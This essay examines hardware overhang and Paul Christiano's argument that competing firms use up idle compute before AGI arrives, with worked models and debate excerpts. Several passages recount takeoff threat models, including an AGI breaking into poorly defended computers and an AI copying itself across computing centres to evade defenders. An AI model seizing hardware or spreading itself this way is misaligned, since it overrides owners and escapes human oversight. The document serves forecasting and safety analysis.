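# Christiano's argument that competition uses up a hardware overhang before AGI arrives

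## What a hardware overhang is and why it could make the arrival of AGI sudden

A hardware overhang is a stock of computing hardware that people could quickly use for powerful AI once the software exists. The idea is part of a long-running debate about how abruptly artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work that people can, would change the world. If the hardware is already in data centres when somebody finishes the software, the world could go from no AGI to a great many AGIs within days, because nobody would need to make new chips first. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's view of AI progress implies that little computing power would be idle when AGI arrives, because firms buy and use more of it as soon as doing so is profitable.

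Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. AI developers use training compute once to produce a model, and running compute, which many writers call inference compute, each time the model is used. A model can take an enormous amount of compute to train but little to run. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers get the same result with less compute.

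Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a modest effect on the world to having an overwhelming one. There are two common ways to measure its speed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. He called a takeoff fast if this took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Christiano uses economic growth. In his slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, while a fast takeoff has no such earlier period of large effects. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards. Christiano's takeoff can also begin years before AGI, whereas Bostrom measures only from AGI onward.

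### The argument

Stripped down, the case for a sudden arrival has four premises:

1. Hardware gets cheaper on its own schedule, which depends on the whole market for chips and hardly at all on progress towards AGI.
2. The missing piece for AGI is software.
3. The software arrives late, well after a single copy of an AGI would have become affordable to run.
4. When it does arrive, its owners (or the AGI itself) can take over much of the existing hardware at once, and run many copies, or faster or larger ones.

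If all four hold, the first AGI has company almost immediately, and the world gets little warning.

The premise that most needs defending is that the software will arrive late. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a forecast by several prominent AI researchers that processors more powerful than the human brain will become cheap within a few decades, that the software will follow within two decades of that, and that human-level AI will therefore arrive before 2060. Critics usually dispute the claim about software, because people can own a fast computer without knowing how to program a mind. Sandberg accepted much of this criticism in his blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but machine intelligence had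 not improved nearly as much. Sandberg attributed this to serial bottlenecks in AI research. Researchers have to finish one experiment before they can design the next, and 10,000 researchers working for one year probably cannot do what 1,000 do in ten.

Somebody who accepts this pessimism should expect AGI to arrive suddenly. If the software is easy, the first AGI appears when the hardware is barely good enough, on something like the largest supercomputer of its day, which costs close to the most any research group can afford. Little hardware is left over to run more copies, and further growth can go no faster than the supply of hardware. If the software is hard, hardware keeps improving while researchers fail, and machines are cheap and fast by the time they succeed. Sandberg concluded that it is "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity", a singularity being the runaway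 change that might follow once AI improves AI. He and Shulman therefore argued that AGI would arrive suddenly if it arrived late, but they did not claim that it would be late.

Sandberg was already worried that a late, sharp arrival would leave little time to make the systems docile and would reward whoever cut corners to get there first. He considered removing the software limits right away, while hardware was still scarce, but thought this was presumably very hard, since anyone who could easily do it would have done it. He also considered slowing Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power per dollar, but doubted that anybody would want to.

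Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had worked on the last premise two years earlier, and he does argue for a fast takeoff. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AGI on a cluster of a thousand processors, improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. Then it breaks into poorly defended computers on the internet, or finds profitable work and rents a bigger cloud. Its software is no better, but it now has perhaps 10,000 times the compute. Even if that makes its rate of improvement only ten times faster, every later improvement also runs on all the new machines. He compared this with the brains of human ancestors, which grew about fivefold over some five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. The software has to be good enough to use the extra machines,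 so he would not have feared Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense facts with rules for reasoning over them, even on a computer the size of the Moon.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky's longer treatment, applies the arithmetic of nuclear chain reactions to self-improvement. If *k* is the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement produces, the process dies out when *k* is below one and grows when it is above one. Adding hardware to an unchanged design could push *k* above one, much as adding uranium bricks does in a reactor. In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes how this might happen, with an incautious group that has a lot of computers getting excited about early results and trying the design on a hundred thousand times as much compute.

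Yudkowsky's evidence that more hardware would help so much comes from evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the gain in ability did not take an exponential increase in size. He read this as support for models in which an AI makes large gains by acquiring existing computers. The evidence is thin, because evolution was changing the brain's wiring as well as its size, and Yudkowsky himself wrote that he saw very little way to estimate the chance of a system taking off from added hardware alone. He also gave more weight to another route to a fast takeoff, in which an AI rewrites its own methods, so his conclusion does not depend on the argument about idle hardware.

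Bostrom's book frames the argument with an equation in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power (the effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how strongly the system resists improvement). *Superintelligence 6*, an October 2014 reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists hardware among the inputs with potentially low recalcitrance, since a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it. How far it could grow this way depends on how much hardware it already uses. If the first AGI runs on one $1,000 computer, a million dollars pays for a thousand copies. If it already fills the world's largest supercomputer, the project can't expand like this. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff, on his own scale, was likely but that a slow one couldn't be ruled out, which is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. One reader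 in the discussion under the guide was not persuaded even of this, and found it surprising that a project would reach human level without already using a lot of hardware, if hardware is cheap and helpful.

The book also argued that faster hardware progress would lead to a larger overhang when AGI arrives, according to *Superintelligence 27*, the same reading group's guide to a later chapter. A larger overhang would give people less chance to respond during the transition and give small projects, which Bostrom expected to be less careful about safety, a better chance of building AGI first.

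*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) summarizes the whole argument for general readers. They called the phenomenon "computing overhang" and named it as one of two things that could make the transition sudden. The other was AI that improves itself. They wrote that copies of the first human-level AI might soon outnumber people and might run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds.

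The definition that best fits this tradition comes from *Hardware overhang* (2018), a short entry by AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting. In a hardware overhang, enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time anybody develops the software, so as soon as there is one such system, there are probably many. The entry also describes the alternative, in which the software comes before the hardware to run it is cheap, so the first powerful AI is very expensive and therefore stays rare. AI Impacts takes no position on which is more likely. The entry does not argue for a fast takeoff and says only that an overhang might amplify the effect of human-level AI.

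### Copies on the first day

Let *H* be the compute per second that people could switch to AGI at short notice, and let *h* be the compute per second that one copy needs to work at human speed. Then *H*/*h* copies can start on the first day. If, for illustration, *H* is 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second and *h* is 10<sup>15</sup>, that is 100,000 copies. Their owner could instead run 1,000 copies a hundred times as fast, to the extent that the program can be split efficiently among processors. It is harder to say whether the same chips could make one much cleverer mind.

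Now let the same software arrive ten years earlier. Suppose that the stock always represents the same amount of money, say $1 billion, and that compute per dollar doubles every 18 months. Ten years contain nearly seven doublings, a factor of about 100. The stock is then only 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, which is enough for 1,000 copies, and each copy occupies $1 million of hardware where it would later have needed $10,000. Move the date back by about 25 years and a single copy takes up the entire billion dollars' worth, which is the expensive and rare AI of the AI Impacts entry. More generally, if the stock doubles every *d* years and the software arrives *L* years after the stock could first run one copy, then

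*H*/*h* = 2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>.

The number of copies grows exponentially with the delay, which is why the lateness of the software matters so much to the argument.

The calculation makes the argument look stronger than it is in two ways. First, it treats *h* as a constant, although algorithmic progress lowers it over time. Software from ten years earlier would probably need more compute per copy, so an early arrival would be even less sudden than the example suggests, but some of the abundance of copies in a late arrival would come from better methods rather than from hardware. Second, *H* includes machines that other people own and are already using. Anyone who wants all of them quickly would have to outbid the current users or steal the machines.

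A more practical measure is the overhang ratio, which is the compute that the best-funded project could obtain at short notice divided by the most that any project now uses. If the largest project uses $10 million worth of compute and the best-funded one could get $1 billion worth, the ratio is 100, and the best-funded project could apply 100 times as much compute to a good new idea almost overnight. If the largest project already uses everything that money can quickly buy, the ratio is 1, and no project can suddenly use much more than that, even though the world may still contain a vast number of other chips.

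### Three meanings of the term

Most of the writers above were thinking about compute for running an AGI, and had in mind hardware that is idle before AGI arrives, or at least busy with something other than AI. In 2008 or 2010, people pictured AGI as a program that somebody would eventually work out how to write, and the work of producing it as mainly thinking.

The term "hardware overhang" is also used for an effect of training. A project that needs a huge amount of compute to train its model has to assemble the machines beforehand, and when the training run ends, the same machines are free to run copies of the model. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, describes this as an overhang in its own right. It would exist even if every chip had been in use until the training run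 ended.

The term can also refer to room for better software on the same chips. Yudkowsky came close to this meaning in *Hard Takeoff*, when he wrote of "a subtler sort of hardware overhang". The processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, and he suspected that a well-designed program on a midsize cluster could think much faster than a person. Researchers lacked the knowledge to use that speed, and buying more processors would not supply it. The recent form of the idea is the software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve the software faster and faster. To model this process in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden had to estimate, among other things, how far today's software is from its effective limits.

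Christiano's reply concerns hardware that sits idle before AGI. A firm that has spent all its available money on chips and keeps them all busy has no idle hardware. It could still finish a training run and then use the whole data centre to run copies of the trained model, or find a method that runs ten times as many copies on the chips it already owns.

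## How firms' spending would use up the idle hardware: Christiano's argument step by step

Christiano never wrote this argument out in one place. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) makes a general case for slow takeoff and answers nine arguments for a fast one, none of which is about idle hardware. He added more in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online debate that began with Yudkowsky's comments on the essay.

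Christiano argues that before anybody can build AGI, somebody can build something slightly worse that is nearly as valuable. People expect this, so they spend heavily, and each step up in compute pays for itself. By the time AGI arrives, the leading firms are therefore already using about as much hardware as they can get, and whoever builds it can't suddenly multiply its compute by a thousand. This last step is a close inference from Christiano's view.

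Christiano's argument works only if the value of AI rises fairly smoothly with the compute used and firms can see this. Firms also need the money to buy more compute, and rivals who will buy it if they don't.

### A slightly worse AI comes first

The argument rests on the claim that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than the thing itself, so the worse version usually comes first. Christiano thought history mostly fits this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He also thought that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.

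This matters for hardware because customers' spending on AI pays for it. If an AI with half the compute is worth half as much, or even a tenth as much, firms have customers at every stage and can spend more on hardware as their AI improves. If AI is worth almost nothing until it crosses some threshold, there is no revenue to fund that spending, and the chips stay in other uses until somebody builds an AI that crosses it.

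Yudkowsky's comparison of human and chimpanzee brains looks like a counterexample, since a modest increase in size came with an enormous gain in ability. Christiano replied that optimization tends to change the trait being optimized smoothly, while other traits can jump. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and the ability to do science and engineering was a side effect. AI developers will be trying to make useful systems from the beginning, so he expected usefulness to improve much more steadily. This is a good reason to give the chimpanzee comparison less weight, but it doesn't show that a smooth path to AGI exists.

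When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this, Christiano said that the size of any jump depends on how early people build the first version of a technology. If they build it only after it would already be a very big deal, its arrival is a shock. He thought people usually build it somewhat earlier than that. His example was Codex, OpenAI's then-new model for writing computer code. Yudkowsky thought Codex had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, but Christiano considered it almost useless so far and expected it to improve fairly smoothly with each doubling in size or year of research.

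In 2018, Christiano also answered the argument that AGI might arrive as a by-product of other work. He expected people to see it coming and invest heavily. By the time incredibly powerful AI appeared, he wrote, crazy things would already be happening and everyone would probably be "freaking out". Even a firm that doesn't believe in AGI would behave as he predicted if it noticed that last year's larger model earned more than it cost.

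### Half the money, six months earlier

Christiano comes closest to a reply about hardware in the essay's "Train vs. test" section, where he answers the worry that scaling up a trained model will produce a sudden leap. Suppose that a project can find $*X* to build an AGI capable of taking over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, a rival would almost certainly have gained by spending half as much on an AGI that could "merely radically transform the world", because it would have made enormous profits in the meantime. He made the same argument about force. If an AGI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival could have spent less money earlier to get a fairly large advantage, and used it to take the owner's property.

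The argument depends heavily on competition between firms. Without competitors, a firm could wait for chips to get cheaper and collect the profits later, but a firm that waits six months while it has competitors loses those months of profits to whoever moves first, and perhaps much more.

Christiano took only one step back in time, but his reasoning can be repeated. If the final system costs $10 billion, then by this argument a $5 billion system would come six months earlier, a $2.5 billion system six months before that, and so on. Ten halvings lead back five years, to a system that cost about $10 million. Over those five years, spending doubles every six months, or quadruples every year, and no project has much more than twice the budget of the one before.

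At each step of the argument, the next system must look likely to earn back its cost from customers. The $10 million system, for example, must look likely to earn back $10 million, though it doesn't have to transform the world. Suppose that systems costing more than $100 million but less than $10 billion are no more useful than the $100 million one. Spending then stops at $100 million, because no firm gains by spending a little more, and the first firm to try $10 billion increases spending a hundredfold in one step. In that case, competition leaves a hardware overhang between those two prices.

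The $*X*/2 argument also assumes that investors can find the money in time. The essay *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* cites the passage as a consequence of assuming "rough investment efficiency". For a less powerful AGI, according to the essay, the value depends on how far investors can overcome frictions and uncertainty to fund enormous training costs up front. Training is awkward to finance because the developer pays for the whole run before anybody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. A series of doublings reduces this uncertainty, because each model is evidence about the next. An investor who has seen the $2.5 billion system takes a smaller gamble on the $5 billion one than an investor who has seen nothing above $10 million.

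### Why AlphaGo could jump

AlphaGo is a well-known case of AI progress that wasn't gradual. In March 2016 the program, made by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Two years earlier Bostrom had written in *Superintelligence* that Go programs might beat the human champion in about a decade if they kept improving at their recent rate.

Christiano's explanation was that hardly anybody had been spending money on Go. Single programmers had written some of the best earlier programs, whereas DeepMind had a large team and far more compute. He reckoned that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980 (a stone is a unit of the head start given to a weaker player). After raising his estimate several times, he put AlphaGo's successors about ten years ahead of that trend. Go was a small-scale example of a hardware overhang. Plenty of computers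 existed that could have made Go programs stronger, but before DeepMind, nobody working on Go had the money or the motive to use them.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed whether AGI could arrive in this way, Yudkowsky stated the competition argument on Christiano's behalf. He said that DeepMind made sharp progress by spending heavily, but that nobody will be able to do that with AGI, because by then everybody in the field will already be spending what they can afford, as in a highly competitive manufacturing industry. Christiano agreed. He said his view definitely predicted that things are easier to improve when people have spent little on them than when they have spent a lot, and separately that people would spend "a boatload of money" on all of the technologies relevant to AGI.

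The prediction about neglected fields deserves more confidence than the one about spending, because it is close to common sense and Go supports it. The spending prediction is a forecast about investors, and Go isn't evidence for it because investors had stayed away from Go. Yudkowsky's main objection was to this forecast. He thought the decisive technology might come from outside the crowded field, where few people were looking.

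Christiano added that a field doesn't need trillions of dollars to be safe from an AlphaGo-style jump. Such a jump happens when a large lab takes over from individual programmers, and even then it takes more like a few years than a few days. Once several large labs are competing, they have already found the easy improvements, so a newcomer can't make a huge gain cheaply. As a rough test, he said it would count against his view if $*X* of research produced something worth far more than $*X*, although even a tenfold return wouldn't surprise him in a case chosen because it worked.

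He imagined investment growing until the main limit was the supply of skilled people. This isn't quite enough to support the reply about hardware, because spending on AI can be very high without the hardware being fully used. A firm that can't hire enough researchers may have money left over, which it could spend on chips if somebody found a good use for them.

### When the profitable amount catches up with the affordable amount

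Suppose that a firm gets value *V*(*C*) from using *C* units of compute, and that each unit costs *p*. Buying one more unit pays as long as

*V*′(*C*) > *p*,

where *V*′(*C*) is the extra value that the next unit brings. The firm stops when the two are equal. To take an invented case, let *V*(*C*) be $20 million times the square root of *C*, so that each extra unit helps less than the one before, and let *p* be $1 million. The firm then buys 100 units. It pays $100 million and gets $200 million of value.

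If better methods double the value of any amount of compute, the same firm buys 400 units. If the price of compute halves instead, it also buys 400, so its total spending rises from $100 million to $200 million.

But the firm doesn't buy all the compute it can afford. Say it could raise $10 billion, enough for 10,000 units at the original price. It uses only 100, because the 101st would lose money. If this is both the best-funded and the largest project, the overhang ratio (compute within reach divided by compute in use) is 100, even though nobody has made a mistake. Competition removes the overhang only if AI becomes more valuable, or compute cheaper, fast enough for the amount of compute that is profitable to use to catch up with the amount the firm can afford.

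How long that takes depends on two growth rates. Let *R*<sub>0</sub> be the overhang ratio today. If the largest project's use of compute grows by a factor *u* each year, and the compute that the best-funded project could obtain grows by a factor *a*, then after *t* years the ratio is

*R*(*t*) = *R*<sub>0</sub> × (*a*/*u*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

The ratio falls whenever *u* exceeds *a*, and it reaches 1 after ln *R*<sub>0</sub> / ln(*u*/*a*) years. In another invented example, the ratio starts at 1,000, use quadruples each year (the pace of the repeated halvings above, if prices stay the same), and available compute grows by 40% a year.

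| Year | Largest project's use | Compute available to the best-funded project | Overhang ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 4 | 1,400 | 350 |
| 2 | 16 | 1,960 | 123 |
| 3 | 64 | 2,744 | 43 |
| 4 | 256 | 3,842 | 15 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5,378 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 7,530 | 1.8 |

The overhang is gone after about 6.6 years. After that, the largest project can grow only as fast as the hardware supply, so its growth drops from 300% a year to 40%. If AGI arrives in year 8, its developer will have no idle hardware to expand onto.

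If AGI arrives in year 3, however, the best-funded project can still obtain 43 times as much compute as anybody is using, even though firms have increased their use 64-fold, as Christiano expects. The largest project would need about 2.7 years to grow that much at the usual pace, but a project with a sufficiently exciting result could do it as quickly as it could sign the contracts.

The outcome also depends on the growth rates, more than on the size of the initial overhang. An overhang of 100 instead of 1,000 runs out in 4.4 years instead of 6.6. But if use only doubles each year, an overhang of 1,000 lasts more than 19 years. If use grows by 30% a year while available compute grows by 40%, the overhang gets bigger every year, so the fact that firms are spending more on AI and buying more chips doesn't by itself show that the overhang is shrinking.

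Christiano's forecast therefore depends on when AGI arrives, because firms need time to build up their spending and a very early AGI would arrive before they had done so. He accepted something similar in Yudkowsky and Christiano, when Yudkowsky asked whether the prediction would change if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said that his prediction would be wrong if this meant a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that captures its energy, used here to mean technology far beyond our own). In that case, some important assumptions behind the forecast would have failed, and he wouldn't trust it much.

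In Christiano's picture, firms use the extra years before AGI to put the hardware to work, so delay makes the overhang smaller, whereas for Shulman and Sandberg a late arrival was the dangerous case. The difference comes from how useful unfinished AI is. Firms will buy hardware for it if every improvement along the way is worth money, but they have no reason to if AGI is a program that does nothing until somebody gets it right.

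Using up an overhang still has a downside. Between year 0 and year 6 in the table, compute for the largest project grows much faster than hardware alone would allow, and AI presumably improves faster as well. Christiano thought a steep rise in investment just before AGI could make takeoff faster. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* takes a similar approach, with separate overhangs for investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, each with a size and a rate at which developers use it up. In its scenario with little time left before AGI, increasing investment can greatly raise the maximum speed of takeoff, partly because developers can run more AI researchers at the start. Spending that exhausts the overhang before AGI is therefore reassuring if it happens early enough, but might not be if it happens in the last year or two.

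### How sure Christiano was

Christiano thought slow takeoff more likely, but he didn't rule out a fast one. He thought frictions were a more plausible cause of fast takeoff than a sudden jump in AI from much slower than human researchers to much faster. Frictions are things that stop people from doing what would be profitable, such as regulation, caution, or investors who don't believe the forecasts. In the fast takeoff he pictured, investment in AI research would never have risen above about 1% of the economy.

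In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano said a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the AI could do, and then one day became willing. Likewise, if something holds spending down while chips keep improving, the hardware overhang grows, and firms can use all of it at once when the obstacle disappears.

He also admitted that some of what he saw looked like evidence for Yudkowsky's view. In the comments under the transcript, he listed examples he said he saw constantly, including AI labs failing to invest in scaling up their models. A lab that could profitably train a larger model but doesn't leaves a hardware overhang for somebody else to use. Christiano thought the evidence on the other side was stronger, and he offered to bet on almost any question about AI progress.

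Christiano expected AI progress to accelerate quickly even if few chips were idle. He suggested that once AI had doubled the speed of the whole field of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three.

Christiano's most specific concession to Yudkowsky was that his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if people jumped from having spent $100 billion on research and development *ever* to spending $1 trillion in a single year. Steady growth would produce such a jump only if spending grew elevenfold a year. When annual spending grows by a constant factor *g*, each year's spending is *g* − 1 times the total of all previous years, so even fourfold growth, which is already very fast, makes each year's spending only three times that total.

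## What competition may leave unspent: unknown methods, freed hardware and more efficient software

### Methods that nobody is scaling

Firms can only spend heavily on methods they know about. Suppose the largest project spends $10 billion on compute, which is all it can raise, but AGI depends on an obscure method on which nobody has spent more than $10 million. The overhang ratio is then 1 for AI as a whole but 1,000 for the obscure method, and a firm with a big data centre can close that gap as soon as it switches its chips to the method. Competition makes the problem worse in one respect, because firms racing to scale up known methods are also building the hardware that the unknown one will run on.

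An exchange in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), a discussion page for AI safety researchers, deals with this case. One participant noticed that neither Christiano nor AI Impacts had mentioned hardware overhang in their posts against sudden takeoff. The participant suggested they could reply that any AI that becomes very capable by exploiting idle hardware should follow a slightly earlier one, with somewhat worse algorithms or training data, that exploits the same hardware and becomes somewhat less capable. The answer was that if the hardware is idle because researchers lack some insight, an earlier AI built without that insight can't make good use of the hardware, and one built with it is already the sudden jump.

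The dilemma holds if the insight delivers its full benefit at once. But if the first version gets only a hundredth of the possible benefit out of each chip, and researchers need years of small fixes to get the rest, many AIs will have the insight and still make only modest use of the hardware. So the dispute is about whether new methods work fully from the start or improve gradually, and logic alone won't settle that.

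The thread had opened with the worry that an AI might hack into one computing centre, copy itself there, and use its added ability to break into better-defended ones. It could keep going if its chance of success were above some threshold; otherwise defenders would catch it early. Firms' spending doesn't use up this hardware, because the AI could take over chips that are already in use. One participant recalled Christiano arguing that slightly weaker AIs would already have attacked the easy targets. That helps only if those earlier attacks happen and owners then fix the weaknesses.

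In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky made the objection about unknown methods using the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something that people could know but few yet do. He said that on Christiano's view, nobody could spend $1 billion on compute for the key path to AGI before somebody else had spent $100 million on it, because everyone would know the path and what it was worth. Yudkowsky thought technology rarely works like this. He gave the examples of the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first atomic pile, which were odd prototypes in big fields where most of the money was going to other work. He allowed that AGI might come from an approach everybody was already pursuing, but he wouldn't assume this by default.

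Christiano agreed that a single AI project can be useless until somebody tells its developers the right trick. He expected this to happen all the time, but not to the best projects, which have already made the easy improvements. A newcomer could still overtake them by improving faster. In that case, Christiano bet that people would start using the new method while it was still slightly worse than the old one, rather than waiting until it was far ahead.

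In a more recent version of the objection, competition has an even smaller role. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that large language models (LLMs), the networks behind today's chatbots, will never become AGI, and that somebody will eventually find a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the human brain's. His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the brain. Its design is simple enough to fit in the genome, yet people with that one design invented farming, science and rockets. He guesses that training a human-level AGI this way would take about one gaming graphics chip, a thousand times less compute than developers were using to train LLMs in 2022. He thinks getting from the first clearly relevant results to superintelligence might take zero to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years.

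If Byrnes is right, the series of ever larger and more profitable systems in Christiano's argument never begins. A project that needs so little compute doesn't need customers to pay for it, and its engineers would rather improve the system than sell it. The world would already have enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies. Byrnes also answers the claim that advantages such as speed and copying would appear earlier and make up for some other weakness. He says that weakness would have to hold the system back and be slow to fix, and he can't see what it would be. This is a fair challenge, but his inability to name the obstacle is weak evidence about an algorithm that nobody has written, and the estimate of one graphics chip depends on opinions about what the brain computes.

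Byrnes explains why nobody has found the algorithm, despite the money at stake, by comparing it with the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. An idea can go undiscovered for a long time even when the reward for finding it is large. He doesn't expect LLMs to find the algorithm by themselves, because he thinks they will remain research tools, like search engines and code libraries. If AI does find it, the firms with the most AI and the most chips will probably be first. That would make a leap by an obscure group less likely, but one of those firms could still switch a whole data centre to the new method at once.

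Alternatives to LLMs are now also well funded. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) reports on investments in them and quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, as saying that scaling LLMs won't produce human-level AI. How much existing work would carry over to a new method depends on how different it is from LLMs. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander treats AI methods as a family tree and asks how recent an ancestor AGI and LLMs would share. He expects AGI to use neural networks and probably deep learning. The more closely the new method is related to LLMs, the sooner today's firms would recognize it and test it at scale.

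AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked at how often technologies have jumped ahead, using 38 historical trends such as the height of buildings and the speed of Atlantic crossings. It measured each jump by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. It found 63 events that put at least one trend ten or more years ahead, but only ten that clearly put at least one trend more than a century ahead. Twelve of the trends, or 32%, had at least one of these century-plus jumps.

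That 32% is much too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. A comment on *a prior for technological discontinuities* explains that it is the share of already strong candidates that survived the last checks. The two AI trends in the study were smooth by its standard. Chess ratings never jumped by ten years' worth of progress at once between 1984 and 2018, and neither did image recognition accuracy when AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom, appeared in 2012. The image comparison is weak evidence because it had only two earlier years of competition results.

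In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that planes had been getting faster for years but couldn't compete on this route until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The jump would have astonished only people who followed ships and not planes. A new AI method could likewise improve steadily with little notice and then pass LLMs in one step.

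The case of nuclear weapons should worry Christiano most. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT by weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace notes that people understood the possibility only when it was already worth a huge effort, and that the Manhattan Project then cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A hardware overhang would turn into a jump in the same way, with people understanding the possibility late and then quickly spending a lot on it.

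In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a transcript from the same series of debates, Carl Shulman sided with Christiano. He said that measured progress in software doesn't jump ten years' worth in a single year, and that it is even smoother on measures that matter to large markets. But he also said people had been wrong not to scale up neural networks over the previous decade as far as their money allowed. Firms had left affordable compute unused even though the method was already known.

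Nuclear weapons also have a threshold, and so does the chain-reaction model that Yudkowsky applied to self-improving AI. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that a reactor behaves completely differently when each neutron leads to 1.001 new ones instead of 0.999. If improvement starts at one unit and each unit leads to 0.999 units in the next round, the total never exceeds 1,000 units. At 1.001, the total grows without limit and reaches about 22 million units after 10,000 rounds.

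After 100 rounds, though, the totals are 95 and 105. Just above the threshold, growth is slow unless the rounds are very short, as they are in a nuclear bomb. If each round of AI research took a day, the pace of improvement at 1.001 would take almost two years to double. A sudden takeoff therefore needs something, such as idle hardware, to push the number well above one. Christiano answered that if an AI could take off in a day, an AI from years earlier could have taken off in a month, and would have done so first.

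### Hardware that training leaves free

A firm that has spent all it can on a known method still gets a burst of capacity when it finishes training a model. Take a model with *N* = 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and *D* = 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of training text. A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than a word. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about 2. Training therefore costs

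6*ND* = 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

A cluster that does this in 100 days performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second. Generating a token takes 2*N*, or 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP, so the same cluster could then generate about 7 million tokens a second. That is enough for roughly 700,000 streams of text at 10 tokens a second, which is faster than people talk.

The size of the model drops out of this calculation. If *T* is the length of the training run in seconds, the cluster can generate

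6*ND* / (2*NT*) = 3*D*/*T*

tokens a second. A model ten times as large needs ten times the compute for each token, but it also needs a cluster ten times as large to train in the same time. More training text or a shorter run means more copies. Competition encourages firms to do both, so it may well enlarge the burst.

The 700,000 streams would do the work of fewer than 700,000 workers. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models, because they spend much of the time fetching parameters from memory. If the cluster ran at only a fifth of its training speed, it could run 140,000 streams. If the model also wrote nine tokens of reasoning for every token of useful output, the cluster would produce as much finished work as 14,000 streams without that overhead. A firm would also lose revenue from customers on every chip it kept for its own use. Even so, 14,000 tireless researchers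 would be a very large staff, and a firm that expected them to produce something extraordinary would willingly turn some customers away.

A better reply is that the firm could also copy its previous model. In Christiano's view, that model is nearly as good and only months old, so when training ends the firm replaces hundreds of thousands of workers with the same number of slightly better ones. People would notice a sudden change only if the new model could do something important, most obviously AI research, that no number of copies of the old one could do.

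### Better software on the same chips

Halving the compute an algorithm needs has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that takes a significant share of the world's computing power to run. It might be clever enough to find algorithms and chip designs that soon lead to a thousand smarter-than-human AIs, each thinking thousands of times faster than people. As evidence that such gains are possible, they note that a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. The comparison suggests that AI is far from the limits of efficiency. But it doesn't show how long the improvements would take to find, or how much would come from software rather than chips, and only software could spread to existing machines within days.

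Tom Davidson tried to estimate this in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He measured progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so doubling either one counts the same. He defined takeoff as the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. He guessed that the second AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible to him.

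In his model, covering that distance took about 12 years with human researchers and investors alone, and about five when AI helped with the research. Over many runs with different assumptions, the median was about three years. One run in ten took less than ten months, and one in ten took more than 12 years. He thought superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year.

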